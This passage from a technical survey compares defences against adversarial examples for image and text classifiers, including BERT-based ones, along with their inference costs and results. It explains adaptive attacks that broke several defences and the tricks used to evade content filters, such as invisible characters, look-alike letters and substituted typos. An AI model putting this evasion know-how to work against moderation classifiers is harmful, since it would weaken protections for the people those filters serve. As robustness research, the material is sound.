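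Here a is a feature value, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its channel over the training images. Suppose μ = 0.5, σ = 0.4 and α = 0.25. Every value from 0.4 to 0.6 then becomes 0.5, while a value of 0.75 stays the same. An attacker who moves the feature from 0.43 to 0.58 does not change the output, but moving it from 0.59 to 0.61 raises the output from 0.5 to 0.61, which is more than five times the change in the input. Because of this jump, the operator has no finite Lipschitz constant, so MeanSparse cannot provide the certificates described in the previous section.

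The developer freezes the weights, runs the training images through the network once to measure each channel, and inserts the operator before the activation functions. The pass took under two minutes on CIFAR-10 and about an hour and a half on ImageNet. The developer then tries several values of α and keeps the one that gives the best robust accuracy without noticeably lowering clean accuracy.

The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after this change, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack.

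| Test | Network | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68 → 93.63 | 73.71 → 75.28 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54 → 95.49 | 84.97 → 87.28 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22 → 75.17 | 42.67 → 44.78 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | Swin-L | 78.92 → 78.86 | 59.56 → 62.12 |

On other large networks, MeanSparse made a PGD attack 2% slower on CIFAR-10 and 3% slower on ImageNet. The attack consists mostly of forward and backward passes, so MeanSparse probably slows ordinary predictions by a similar amount.

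MeanSparse depends on adversarial training. When Amini and colleagues added it to an ordinary ResNet-18 with α = 0.35, accuracy under attack rose from 49.1% to 56.4% at a perturbation size of 1/255, but was still only 0.03% at 4/255.

The operator also masks gradients, as Amini and colleagues acknowledge. Inside the flat band the output is constant, so no gradient passes through. In one of their two tests for this on an adversarially trained ResNet-18, MeanSparse with α = 0.2 raised accuracy under the black-box Square Attack from 57.4% to 60.3%. This suggests that masked gradients don't explain the whole gain, although Square Attack relies on small changes in the classifier's scores, and the flat band can hide some of them.

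The other test was an adaptive version of PGD, which maximises

L(θ, x + δ, y) − λ · Σᵢ ‖mᵢ ⊙ (zᵢ(x + δ) − zᵢ(x))‖

Here zᵢ is the list of features entering the i-th operator, mᵢ is 1 for every feature in the flat band and 0 for the rest, and ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. The penalty steers the attack away from changes that MeanSparse would block. With α = 0.2, robust accuracy was 53.9% under ordinary PGD and 53.6% under this attack, compared with 51.6% for the network without MeanSparse.

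An attacker could also push features across the edge of the band, where the output jumps. The attacker could find such changes by keeping the operator in the forward pass but ignoring it when computing gradients, as attackers do with defences that round pixel values. Another way is to attack the original network and try the resulting images on the network with MeanSparse. Amini and colleagues report neither test. Most of the network's robustness comes from adversarial training and does not depend on the results of these tests, but the one or two points that MeanSparse adds are less certain.

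Projection onto robust features is a related idea that adds no operations at all. Singh and colleagues, in *Robust Feature Inference*, keep only those directions in the last layer's features that they estimate to be most robust. If P is the projection, h the features and w a class's weights, the class's logit becomes

w · (Ph) = (Pw) · h

The developer can therefore store the projected weights Pw in place of a class's original weights w. If P keeps the first of two features and drops the second, a class with weights (2, 5) gets the weights (2, 0). The directions that P discards are fixed before deployment, whereas PuRE has to find a new direction for each text. Unlike MeanSparse, the projection creates no flat regions. It improves robustness only if the discarded directions help attackers more than they help the classifier.

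### The multi-resolution self-ensemble

MeanSparse and most of the strongest image defences start from adversarial training. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) reported similar robustness without adversarial training, using a network that combines several views of an image with predictions from several of its layers.

The defence makes four copies of a CIFAR-10 image at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels per side. It adds noise, shifts each copy slightly and varies its contrast and colour. It then resizes the copies to the same size and stacks them into an input with 12 colour channels instead of three. The network classifies the whole stack at once.

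The second part relies on the finding that an attack on a network's last layer barely affects the middle layers. If an attack makes the network label a dog a car, the features halfway through still look like those of a dog. Fort and Lakshminarayanan therefore trained a small linear classifier on each layer and combined the predictions with a rule they call CrossMax:

1. Subtract each layer's highest logit from all its logits, so that its top class scores 0.
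2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer gives it.
3. Give each class its third-highest score across the layers, or the median when combining separate networks.

Suppose three predictors give "cat" and "dog" the logits (4, 1), (3, 2) and (0, 20), and an attack has fooled only the third. Averaging gives 2.3 for cat and 7.7 for dog, so the attack succeeds. Step 1 turns the logits into (0, −3), (0, −1) and (−20, 0), and step 2 changes nothing here. The medians are 0 for cat and −1 for dog, so the combined prediction is cat despite the third predictor's overconfidence.

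The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, that Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported at 8/255 under the version of AutoAttack for randomised models. The first row is based on 128 test images each from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the last two are based on 128 from CIFAR-10 and 512 from CIFAR-100.

| Version | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
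| Several resolutions only | 89.2 | 41.4 | 65.7 | 25.0 |
| With CrossMax over layers | 87.1 | 53.1 | 65.7 | 46.3 |
| Three such networks combined | 90.2 | 71.9 | 67.7 | 48.2 |

The headline results of 72% and 48% come from the last row, so they require three forward passes. A single network needs one pass, plus the small classifiers. However, the network is a ResNet152, and the defence enlarges each CIFAR image to 224×224 pixels, 49 times the original number. The defence's inference computation is low only relative to the same network at the same resolution.

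The images produced by attacks seemed to support the claim. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from a blank image and altered it, with no limit on the size of the change, until the network classified it as a particular class, the result had recognisable features of that class. Attacks on adversarially trained networks often produce such features too, while attacks on ordinary networks tend to produce what looks like noise.

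In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues trained single networks with the published code and built an adaptive attack in stages. The table shows percentage accuracy on 100 test images from each dataset.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
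| Attacking a copy without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Averaging gradients over the random changes | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Best of this attack and a second one | 10.9 | 13.6 |

The largest drop on CIFAR-10 came from an attack that replaces CrossMax with a plain average, finds adversarial images for that copy, and submits them to the real classifier. Many of them fooled it, so CrossMax had mostly made adversarial examples hard to find rather than removing them. The three-network version might have held up somewhat better, but the code for some of the strongest models was not public, and the same attack would apply to them.

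Zhang and colleagues also showed that a simple test could have revealed the flaw in the original evaluation. The evaluator replaces the classifier's last layer and retrains it so that every image has an adversarial example nearby, then runs the attack. If the attack fails on any image, it is too weak. The original attack succeeded only 60% of the time on this test. The test is useful for any defence that changes a network's features, because it checks the attack on a network that differs from the defended one only in its last layer.

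Recognisable attack images turned out to be poor evidence of robustness. Attacks on robust networks often produce them, but so did attacks on this network, which kept little more than a tenth of its accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Fort found a bug in the attack used in an earlier version of the evaluation. The attack measured each stage's changes from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so the total change could exceed the budget as much as tenfold. For the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues saved the final images from their PGD attack and checked them with a separate program.

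### Oscillatory Predictive Learning

The coupled-oscillator network from *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* also trains without adversarial examples. Its method is called Oscillatory Predictive Learning (OPL). Each oscillator is a vector x of length 1, so in two dimensions its state is just an angle, like that of a clock hand. The network updates every oscillator repeatedly:

x ← Π[ x + γ · ( Ωx + Proj( y + Σ J x′ ) ) ]

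Ω rotates the oscillator at a learned rate, y is a pull from the image, and the sum adds learned pulls J from other oscillators x′ at the same and nearby positions. Proj removes the part of the total pull that points along x, and Π scales the updated state back to length 1. Suppose x = (1, 0), γ = 1 and the total pull is (0.5, 0.5), with no rotation from Ω. Proj leaves (0, 0.5), which moves x to (1, 0.5), and Π scales this to (0.89, 0.45), a turn of about 27 degrees.

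Neighbouring oscillators are meant to pull one another into alignment, so that a disturbance in a few of them need not spread. Later layers use only the oscillators' relative angles.

The network first trains for 400 epochs without labels, learning to predict one altered view of an image from another. It then trains for 400 epochs on labelled images with the ordinary loss. The two stages took about 4 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, 358 times fewer than training the WideResNet-94-16 of Bartoldson and colleagues.

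The paper gives no inference time for OPL. The network has three blocks, each of which runs three update steps, so one prediction takes nine updates. The first block computes the pulls between oscillators with a 9×9 convolution over 128 channels. This convolution has nine times as many weights as the usual 3×3 convolution of that width, and it runs three times per prediction. OPL needs no extra forward passes, but operators should compare its speed with that of an ordinary network before assuming it adds no inference time.

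OPL reached 86.8% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 76.6% under the randomised AutoAttack at 8/255, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points over five training runs. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy was 50.4%. The table shows each part's contribution on CIFAR-10, in per cent. The last column uses adversarial images made on an ordinary ResNet-50.

| Network | Clean | Randomised AutoAttack | Transferred PGD |
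|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 82.2 | 0.3 | – |
| ResNet-50, predictive pretraining | 82.0 | 0.2 | – |
| Oscillators only | 85.0 | 65.0 | 67.1 |
| Oscillators and predictive pretraining | 86.8 | 76.6 | 70.6 |

Several of the paper's checks for gradient masking showed no sign of it. Accuracy under PGD fell steadily from 79.8% with ten steps to 76.1% with 100. Accuracy under Square Attack, a black-box attack, was 81.8%, so it was weaker than the gradient-based attacks, as expected when gradients are not masked.

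In the transfer test, images made on an undefended ResNet-50 lowered OPL's accuracy to 70.6%, six points lower than an attack with full access to OPL's weights did. The direct attack must therefore have missed some adversarial examples, so OPL's true robust accuracy is at most 70.6%. OPL lost 16 points of accuracy in this test, whereas the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues lost only 1.3 points to examples from an undefended copy. The OPL paper acknowledges that stronger adaptive attacks may lower its result further.

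The same test suggests that much of the apparent gain from the pretraining could be masking. Pretraining raised accuracy by 11.7 points under the randomised AutoAttack but by only 3.5 points under transferred images, and it also raised clean accuracy by 1.8 points.

Random starting states are probably not the main cause. A deterministic variant, which starts its oscillators from the same state every time, had 85.3% clean and 76.8% robust accuracy. The chain of nine updates is a more likely cause. Each update discards part of the pull and rescales the state, which could make the gradient a poor guide to the best attack.

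The robustness also depends on very specific settings. With four-dimensional oscillators instead of two-dimensional ones, clean accuracy rose to 92.1% but robust accuracy fell to 0.03%. The paper suggests that the extra dimensions let a perturbation avoid the pull towards agreement. They may instead let the attack's gradients through. Training may also be unstable, since two runs listed with identical settings had robust accuracies of 75.9% and 30.1%.

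The simplest way to test the claim is to use the deterministic variant. The paper measured it with the randomised version of AutoAttack, which contains only two attacks, both based on PGD. Evaluators could run the standard version, which has all four attacks, and compare the score directly with those on RobustBench. They should also raise the budget and run the retrained-last-layer test that exposed the weak attack on the self-ensemble.

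An adaptive attack would be even more informative. It could start PGD from the transferred images that already fool OPL, or search on a copy of OPL with fewer update steps or simpler updates, much as Zhang and colleagues removed CrossMax. Transfers from adversarially trained networks are also worth trying, because Awad and colleagues found them far more effective against other robust networks. If OPL stayed near 70% under all these attacks, and independent training runs reproduced the result, that would be strong evidence that an image classifier can become robust without adversarial training.

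## Merging equivalent inputs before classification

A defence can replace every version of a word that an attacker might write with one shared code before classification. The classifier then receives the same input whichever version the attacker chooses, so it gives the same label. The replacement needs only a lookup table, so it adds almost nothing to inference time. This method can give exact guarantees for text, but it fails on all but the simplest images.

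### Shared codes for misspelled words

Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, used shared codes to defend against typos. Their attacker may make one edit to each word by inserting, deleting or replacing a letter, or by swapping two neighbouring letters, but must leave the first and last letters unchanged. This allows 78 versions of "the", 182 of "movie", 78 of "was" and 390 of "miserable", so "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 possible versions. The average SST-2 sentence has about 10⁹⁷ possible versions.

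The defence takes four steps:

1. List 100,000 common English words and link any two that share a possible typo. For example, "aut" could be "at" with an extra letter or "aunt" with one missing.
2. Group linked words into clusters, and use the most frequent word in each cluster as its code.
3. Give each typo the code of the most frequent word it could have come from. A string that could not have come from any listed word becomes a mask token, the placeholder that BERT uses for a hidden word.
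4. Replace every word in the training texts with its code, then fine-tune the classifier as usual. At inference, make the same replacements.

Choosing the clusters is the difficult step. Jones and colleagues illustrate it with "at", "about", "aunt", "abet" and "abrupt". "At" and "about" share no typo, but "at" shares "aet" with "abet", and "about" shares "abot" with "abet". Shared typos also link the other words, so all five are in one connected group. Giving the whole group one code makes typos harmless, but then the classifier cannot distinguish "at" from "about".

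Jones and colleagues balance two costs. The first, S, measures how unstable the codes are, and the second, F, how much meaning they lose:

S = Σ ρ(w) · n(w)

F = Σ ρ(w) · ‖v_w − μ‖²

Here ρ(w) is the relative frequency of word w, and n(w) is the number of distinct codes that its versions can receive. The vector v_w is the one-hot vector for w, and μ is the frequency-weighted average of these vectors in the word's cluster. The algorithm starts with every word in its own cluster and repeatedly makes the merger that most reduces (1 − γ)S + γF, until no merger reduces this sum. Jones and colleagues set γ to 0.3.

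Suppose "at" makes up 60% of the uses of these five words, "about" 30%, "aunt" 5%, "abrupt" 4% and "abet" 1%. Three possible clusterings then have these costs:

| Clusters | S | F | Total at γ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five words together | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| "at", "aunt", "abet" / "about", "abrupt" | 1.01 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Every word separate | 1.12 | 0 | 0.78 |

The two-cluster version has the lowest total. An attacker can change the code of "abet" by writing "abot", which becomes "about", but typos in the other four words have no effect. Some meaning is still lost, since "an abrupt ending" becomes "an about ending".

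The next table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on six language-understanding tasks. The typo corrector is a separate network that tries to restore the original spelling.

| System | Clean | With typos |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2 | 6.6 |
| BERT, trained on random typos | 83.1 | 12.2 |
| Typo corrector and BERT | 78.2 | 35.3 |
| One code per connected group | 72.7 | 70.0 |
| Codes that balance both costs | 76.1 | 71.3 |

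The first three typo figures come from a limited search, so the true values are probably lower. The last two are exact. For 66% of SST-2 sentences, every allowed combination of typos produces the same encoded text, and most of the others produce only a few different texts. The evaluator can run the classifier on all of these texts, which covers every allowed attack.

The balanced codes lower clean accuracy by 10.1 points, largely because words that share a typo often have unrelated meanings. The loss is much smaller if the attacker can only rearrange the inner letters of each word. Exact robust accuracy is then 81.4%, compared with at most 15.7% for ordinary BERT. Rearrangement puts words into groups that never overlap. "Form" and "from" can turn into each other and have exactly the same scrambled versions, so merging them does not require merging other words as well.

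Looking up a code is similar to the embedding lookup that a text model already performs for each word. With a few hundred typos per word, a complete table would have tens of millions of entries, which fits in an ordinary server's memory. The same table can serve many tasks, although each classifier needs fine-tuning on the encoded text.

### Shared codes for synonyms

*Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2019) applies the same idea to synonyms. A word's synonyms are its ten nearest neighbours, within a distance limit, in an embedding designed to keep opposites apart. The algorithm goes through the vocabulary from the most to the least frequent word. When it reaches a word without a code, it assigns the code of the nearest synonym that has one, or uses the word itself as the code if no synonym has one. It then assigns the same code to any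 of the word's synonyms that still lack one.

Suppose "film" is coded first and "movie" gets the same code. If the nearest coded synonym of "picture" is "movie", then "picture" also becomes "film". The order in which words are coded matters because such chains can split a group of synonyms between two codes. Shuffling the vocabulary made the defence weaker.

The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent. Wang and colleagues attacked 200 texts from each dataset. Yahoo! Answers is a collection of questions and answers on ten topics.

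| Dataset | Clean, ordinary | Clean, encoded | Genetic attack, ordinary | Genetic attack, encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 92.3 | 89.5 | 40.7 | 89.3 |
| AG News | 94.6 | 94.1 | 58.5 | 88.5 |
| Yahoo! Answers | 77.7 | 76.2 | 15.7 | 66.4 |

Clean accuracy falls by at most 2.8 points, much less than with typo codes, probably because merged synonyms have similar meanings. But the attacks and the defence used the same embedding to find synonyms, so the codes covered most of the substitutions. Against a different synonym list, the codes would probably lose much of their gain, as ASCC and DNE did in the TextDefender benchmark.

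Wang and colleagues argue that the distinctions lost by merging words matter little. They replaced 10% of the words in AG News articles with random ones, and a convolutional network's accuracy fell by only 2.4%. However, a news article contains many clues to its topic, while a film review's label may depend on one word. On IMDB, robustness peaked at a distance limit of 0.5 and fell at higher limits, as clusters began to include words with different meanings.

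*Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* (2020) criticises fixed codes as too restrictive when test texts differ greatly from the limited training texts. Its method instead replaces words with randomly chosen synonyms, so two versions of a text are no longer certain to become identical.

### Undoing character tricks

Many people who try to evade a content filter add invisible characters or use letters from another alphabet instead of searching for synonyms. *Adversarial Text Normalization* (Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov, 2022) describes a program from Meta that reverses such changes before the classifier tokenizes the text. The program replaces look-alike characters with ordinary letters, removes excess punctuation from inside words, and restores common toxic words that users have partly censored.

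The table shows a hate-speech classifier's scores, in per cent, on a test set called HateCheck. The classifier scored 49.45% on unaltered text.

| Change to the text | Without the program | With the program |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | 0.58 | 49.47 |
| Decorative fonts | 21.95 | 49.38 |
| Look-alike Unicode letters | 40.06 | 49.45 |
| Punctuation inside words | 18.09 | 38.95 |
| Extra spaces | 14.96 | 32.57 |
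| Typos | 45.88 | 45.75 |

The program works best when there is only one plausible way to undo the attacker's change. Deleting invisible characters restores the original text, however many the attacker added. The program removes only some of the added spaces and punctuation, because these also have legitimate uses. It does not try to correct typos.

The program processes about 77 texts per second on a server processor, or 13 milliseconds per text. It needs no forward pass, but a service that receives 1,000 posts per second would have to run 13 copies in parallel. Bitton and colleagues acknowledge that the program affects real-time performance, and they limited it to string operations for this reason.

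### Adding and substituting mask tokens

Two other defences use mask tokens without a table of equivalent words. *[MASK] Insertion for anti-adversarial attacks* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes MI4D, which adds mask tokens numbering 30% of the text's length to the start of every text, in both training and inference. RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 5.4% to 36.4% on SST-2, from 15.8% to 66.7% on AG News and from 0.5% to 56.2% on IMDB, with no loss of clean accuracy.

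MI4D still takes one forward pass, but on a text that is 30% longer. This increases most of the computation by about 30%, and the comparisons between pairs of tokens by 69%. Adding fewer tokens could reduce this overhead, because Hu and colleagues found similar robustness when the added tokens ranged from 10% to 90% of the text's length.

It is less clear why MI4D works. It leaves the altered words in the text, so it does not make any two versions identical. Hu and colleagues offer a geometric proof that inserting mask tokens is at least as good as randomly replacing words with them, but the proof assumes that the chance of a successful defence equals the overlap between two regions of the embedding space. Inserting the mask tokens only at inference gave much of the gain, with 31.8% accuracy on SST-2, compared with 6.1% when inserting them only in training. Testing with calibrated temperatures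 would show whether the mask tokens make the classifier more robust or mainly disturb the scores that guide the attack.

In *Defensive Dual Masking for Robust Adversarial Defense*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) also add mask tokens in training, but at inference they replace suspicious words with mask tokens. The simplest version masks the 20% of tokens in each text that were rarest in the training data, since attacks often replace common words with rare ones. This partly merges inputs, because all the masked words become the same token. BERT's accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose from 4.6% to 63.3% on SST-2 and from 19.1% to 82.3% on AG News.

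These results probably overstate the protection. Yang and colleagues tested on texts that attacks had already altered successfully. When they compared three ways of finding suspicious words, the SST-2 texts attacked with TextFooler contained almost exactly 3,510 altered tokens each time, which suggests that they did not rerun the attack against each version of the defence. An attacker who knew about the masking could restrict the search to common synonyms.

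Yang and colleagues call the detection step lightweight, but their timings show a considerable slowdown. The table gives inference times in seconds.

| Dataset | Ordinary BERT | Classifying masked text | Finding words to mask | Total increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 91% |
| AG News | 2.82 | 2.76 | 1.12 | 38% |
| IMDB | 5.81 | 5.86 | 4.95 | 86% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 1.11 | 1.06 | 0.56 | 46% |

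Finding rare words requires only a frequency table, so a better implementation could probably reduce this overhead. The paper also reports that masking reduces the number of arithmetic operations. However, a standard transformer processes a mask token like any other token, and the classification times barely changed.

### Why the method fails on most images

The same construction shows why pixels are harder to merge. Two pixel values are linked if an attacker could turn both into the same value. With a budget of 8/255, this links any two values up to 16 steps apart, so 0 is linked to 16, 16 to 32, and so on up to 255. All 256 values therefore form one connected group. An encoding that no attack could change would have to give every pixel value the same code, which would make all encoded images identical.

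A useful code therefore has to divide the range somewhere. Rounding to k evenly spaced levels, for a pixel value x between 0 and 1, gives

T(x) = ⌊(k − 1)x + 0.5⌋ / (k − 1)

where the brackets mean rounding down. With eight levels, a value of 127 on the scale from 0 to 255 becomes 109, and 128 becomes 146. An attacker who changes this pixel by a single step changes the network's input by 36 or 37, over four times the budget. If pixel values are evenly spread, about 44% of them are close enough to an edge to cross it within 8/255.

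Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, describe a trade-off in how wide to make the intervals of pixel values. Wide intervals discard information that the network needs, while narrow ones leave more pixels near an interval's edge. They also fitted the levels to the colours in each dataset, but this still did not protect networks well on complex images such as those in CIFAR-10.

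MNIST is an exception because most of its pixels are almost black or almost white. If pixel values are merged into two levels split at 0.5, and an attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.3, a black pixel can rise only to 0.3 and a white one can fall only to 0.7, so neither crosses the threshold. Chen and colleagues could certify some of these predictions.

Rounding also masks gradients, which initially made such defences look strong. When computing gradients, Chen and colleagues replaced it with a smooth substitute:

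g(x) = Σₜ cₜ · exp(−α|x − cₜ|) / Σₜ exp(−α|x − cₜ|)

Here cₜ are the allowed levels. A larger α makes g closer to true rounding, while a smaller one gives more useful gradients.

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, because it exceeds the first six thresholds. It was meant to stop networks from responding almost linearly to small changes, but a small change can still push a value across a nearby threshold. JPEG compression also rounds, but it rounds the strengths of wave patterns in small blocks of the image instead of individual pixels. A small change to the image can still push one of these strengths across a rounding boundary.

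In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked all three kinds of defence. For JPEG and reduced colour depth, they ignored the transformation when computing gradients. For thermometer encoding, they replaced each sudden step with a ramp. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Its last row is for the strongest of five image transformations from one paper, two of which were JPEG and reduced colour depth.

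| Defence | Data | Original attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, about 8/255 | 50 | 0 |
| Thermometer encoding and adversarial training | CIFAR-10, about 8/255 | 80 | 30 |
| Strongest image transformation | ImageNet | Over 60 | 0 |

Thermometer encoding made adversarial training less effective, since adversarial training alone kept 47% accuracy in the same evaluation. This is probably because the network had trained against a weaker attack designed for the encoding. The original results had included a warning sign, as adversarial examples from another network reduced accuracy to 67%, while direct attack reduced it only to 80%.

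### Attacks outside the assumed set

An image attacker can defeat rounding without exceeding the budget. A text attacker may instead have to break the defence's assumptions, which is often easy. The typo codes of Jones and colleagues assume that the first letter stays the same. If an attacker writes "niserable" for "miserable", the string matches no allowed typo and becomes a mask token. A person can still read the word, but the classifier no longer receives what may be the most important word in the review.

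Developers can add more changes to the table, but this links more words together. If one table covers both typos and synonyms, a typo can connect two unrelated groups of synonyms. The developer then has to either merge the groups, which loses meaning, or leave some changes uncovered, which attackers can use. Jones and colleagues also note that attacks that insert whole sentences or rearrange the grammar are harder to cover.

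Bitton and colleagues tested this weakness with a team of security specialists, who wrote 98 altered hate-speech texts using typos, repeated letters, emojis and substitutions such as "@" for "a". For the second half of the session, they had the program's code and were told to bypass it. Across five classifiers, the program raised the average score on these texts only from 39.52% to 41.32%. A developer can add a rule for each new trick without retraining the classifier, but somebody has to notice the trick first.

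## Defences that compute more at inference

A lookup table protects only against the changes its developer listed. A defence that spends more computation on each input can cover unlisted changes, certify predictions of very large networks, or protect a classifier that the operator cannot retrain. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) call such defences reactive, because they act once the input has arrived, and call adversarial training proactive.

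### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns an image classifier f into a new classifier g, which returns the class that f chooses most often when random noise is added to the image:

g(x) = argmax over c of P( f(x + u) = c )

Here u is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker must move the image to change the vote. If f returns the top class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, no change with an ℓ2 length below

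R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

can alter g's prediction. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With two classes, the formula simplifies to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). At σ = 0.5, a class with 90% of the vote has a certified radius of 0.64, and one with 99% has a radius of 1.16.

The proof looks for the least robust classifier that would produce the same votes. Altering the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The top class loses votes fastest if the boundary of f is flat and at right angles to δ, in which case its share falls to

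Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

In the 90% example, a change of length 0.3 lowers the share to 75%, and a change of length 0.64 lowers it to 50%, at which point the label can flip. The proof doesn't depend on the network's design, so it also covers transformers, unlike the Lipschitz certificates.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the operator has to estimate it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) describes the usual procedure:

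1. Classify n noisy copies of the image and count the votes for the most common class.
2. Calculate a lower confidence bound on that class's true probability.
3. If the bound is above 50%, put it into the formula for R. Otherwise, abstain.

Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Fewer copies give smaller certificates, even when every copy agrees. At the same error rate and σ = 0.5, 100 unanimous votes give a lower bound of 93.3%, which limits the radius to 0.75, while 100,000 unanimous votes raise the limit to 1.91. Predicting a label without a certificate needs far fewer copies, because the operator only has to know which class is ahead.

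The table gives results on ImageNet, in per cent, with the best noise level for each radius.

| ℓ2 radius | Noise σ | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67 | 49 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57 | 37 |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44 | 12 |

At a radius of 1, LipNeXt certifies 22.4% of images in a single pass. Smoothing certified far more in 2019, but it needed 100,000 passes for each certificate. The noise also hides detail the classifier needs, so clean accuracy falls as the certified radius grows. The largest radius here is only half of the 6.1 needed to cover every change of 4/255 per value on a 224×224 colour image.

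The base classifier has to recognise noisy images, so developers normally train it on them. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) describes having to train the classifier from scratch as the method's main practical limit. Denoised smoothing avoids retraining the classifier by putting a separate denoiser in front of an existing one.

### Cleaning images with a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise in many small steps. DiffPure, the best-known purification defence, uses such a model to clean an image before classification. It first mixes the image with noise u, now with a standard deviation of 1:

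x′ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · u

Diffusion purification adds noise to the image, uses a diffusion model to remove it step by step, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. For example, it might scale the image's pixel values to 95% and add noise with a standard deviation of 0.32, about ten times an attacker's change of 8/255. The noise should mask the attack while leaving the object recognisable, and the model should replace the lost detail with detail typical of ordinary images. Purification needs no change to the classifier, but every denoising step requires a pass through the diffusion model.

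Purification is hard to evaluate because a white-box attacker must compute gradients through the whole chain of denoising steps, which takes a lot of memory. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) describes an attack that solves this memory problem by processing the chain one segment at a time. The attack lowered the robust accuracy of purification defences by 20% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and by 10% on ImageNet at 4/255.

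Croce and colleagues (2022) found a larger drop in an earlier re-evaluation, *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. They tested nine image defences that adapt the input or the network during inference and take between 2 and 518 times as long as the underlying classifier. The reported robust accuracy of one purification method on CIFAR-10 fell from 69.71% to 33.7% under their attacks. For comparison, a small ResNet-18 with PGD training and averaged weights reaches 50.5% under AutoAttack with a single forward pass.

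None of the nine defences, all from 2022 or earlier, significantly improved on networks that stay fixed at inference, and some made the underlying network less robust. Adapting the input or the network can reduce robustness by pushing images that were barely classified correctly across the decision boundary. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) adds a defence of this kind to adversarially trained networks. It therefore tests the defence with several adaptive attacks and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds.

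### Voting over altered texts

Gaussian noise has no direct equivalent for words, so text versions of smoothing make other random changes. SAFER replaces words with random synonyms, and RanMask replaces random words with mask tokens. Both classify many altered copies of the input and combine the predictions.

RanMask's certificate rests on counting. Suppose a text has 40 words, each copy leaves four of them visible, and the attacker has changed two. The chance that a copy hides both changed words is

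(36 · 35) / (40 · 39) = 81%

Those copies are identical to copies of the original text, so the classifier labels them the same way, and the attacker can influence only the other 19%. If the correct class wins more than 69% of the vote on the original text, no change to any two words can push it below 50%. This guarantee holds for any replacement words, whereas SAFER's certificate covers only the synonyms on its list. But a classifier that sees only four of 40 words has very little information, and leaving more words visible weakens the guarantee.

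Hoang and colleagues measured how long BERT took to classify the IMDB test set with several defences. The table combines these times with the accuracy figures they reported for the same dataset, in per cent. Textual Manifold Defense (TMD) moves a text's embedding towards the region where embeddings of ordinary texts lie.

| Defence | Seconds | Increase in time | Clean | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
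| None | 75 | – | 92.1 | 11.9 |
| FreeLB | 75 | 0% | 92.3 | 28.9 |
| AdvFooler | 77 | 2.6% | 91.9 | 49.1 |
| ASCC | 90 | 20% | 88.5 | 16.9 |
| TMD | 100 | 33.3% | 92.1 | 45.1 |
| RanMask | 1,752 | 2,236% | 92.6 | 35.8 |
| SAFER | 1,772 | 2,263% | 92.1 | 50.5 |

The 20% for ASCC is probably an effect of its implementation, since the text of the same paper says that ASCC adds no overhead.

SAFER and RanMask need to vote over many copies to steady the prediction, because random changes to words disturb the classifier's output much more than AdvFooler's noise in the hidden layers does. Despite the extra time, SAFER was only 1.4 points more accurate than AdvFooler under TextFooler. On AG News, SAFER did worse than FreeLB (46.7% compared with 49.9%). RanMask did better there, with 54.6%, but its clean accuracy was only 90.1%, compared with 95.1% for FreeLB.

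Voting has benefits that accuracy under TextFooler does not measure. An attacker can remove much of AdvFooler's benefit by averaging repeated queries, but a vote over many copies is already an average, so it leaves less randomness to remove. SAFER and RanMask can also produce certificates. In these tests, however, an operator who does not use the certificates gains little from the extra inference time.

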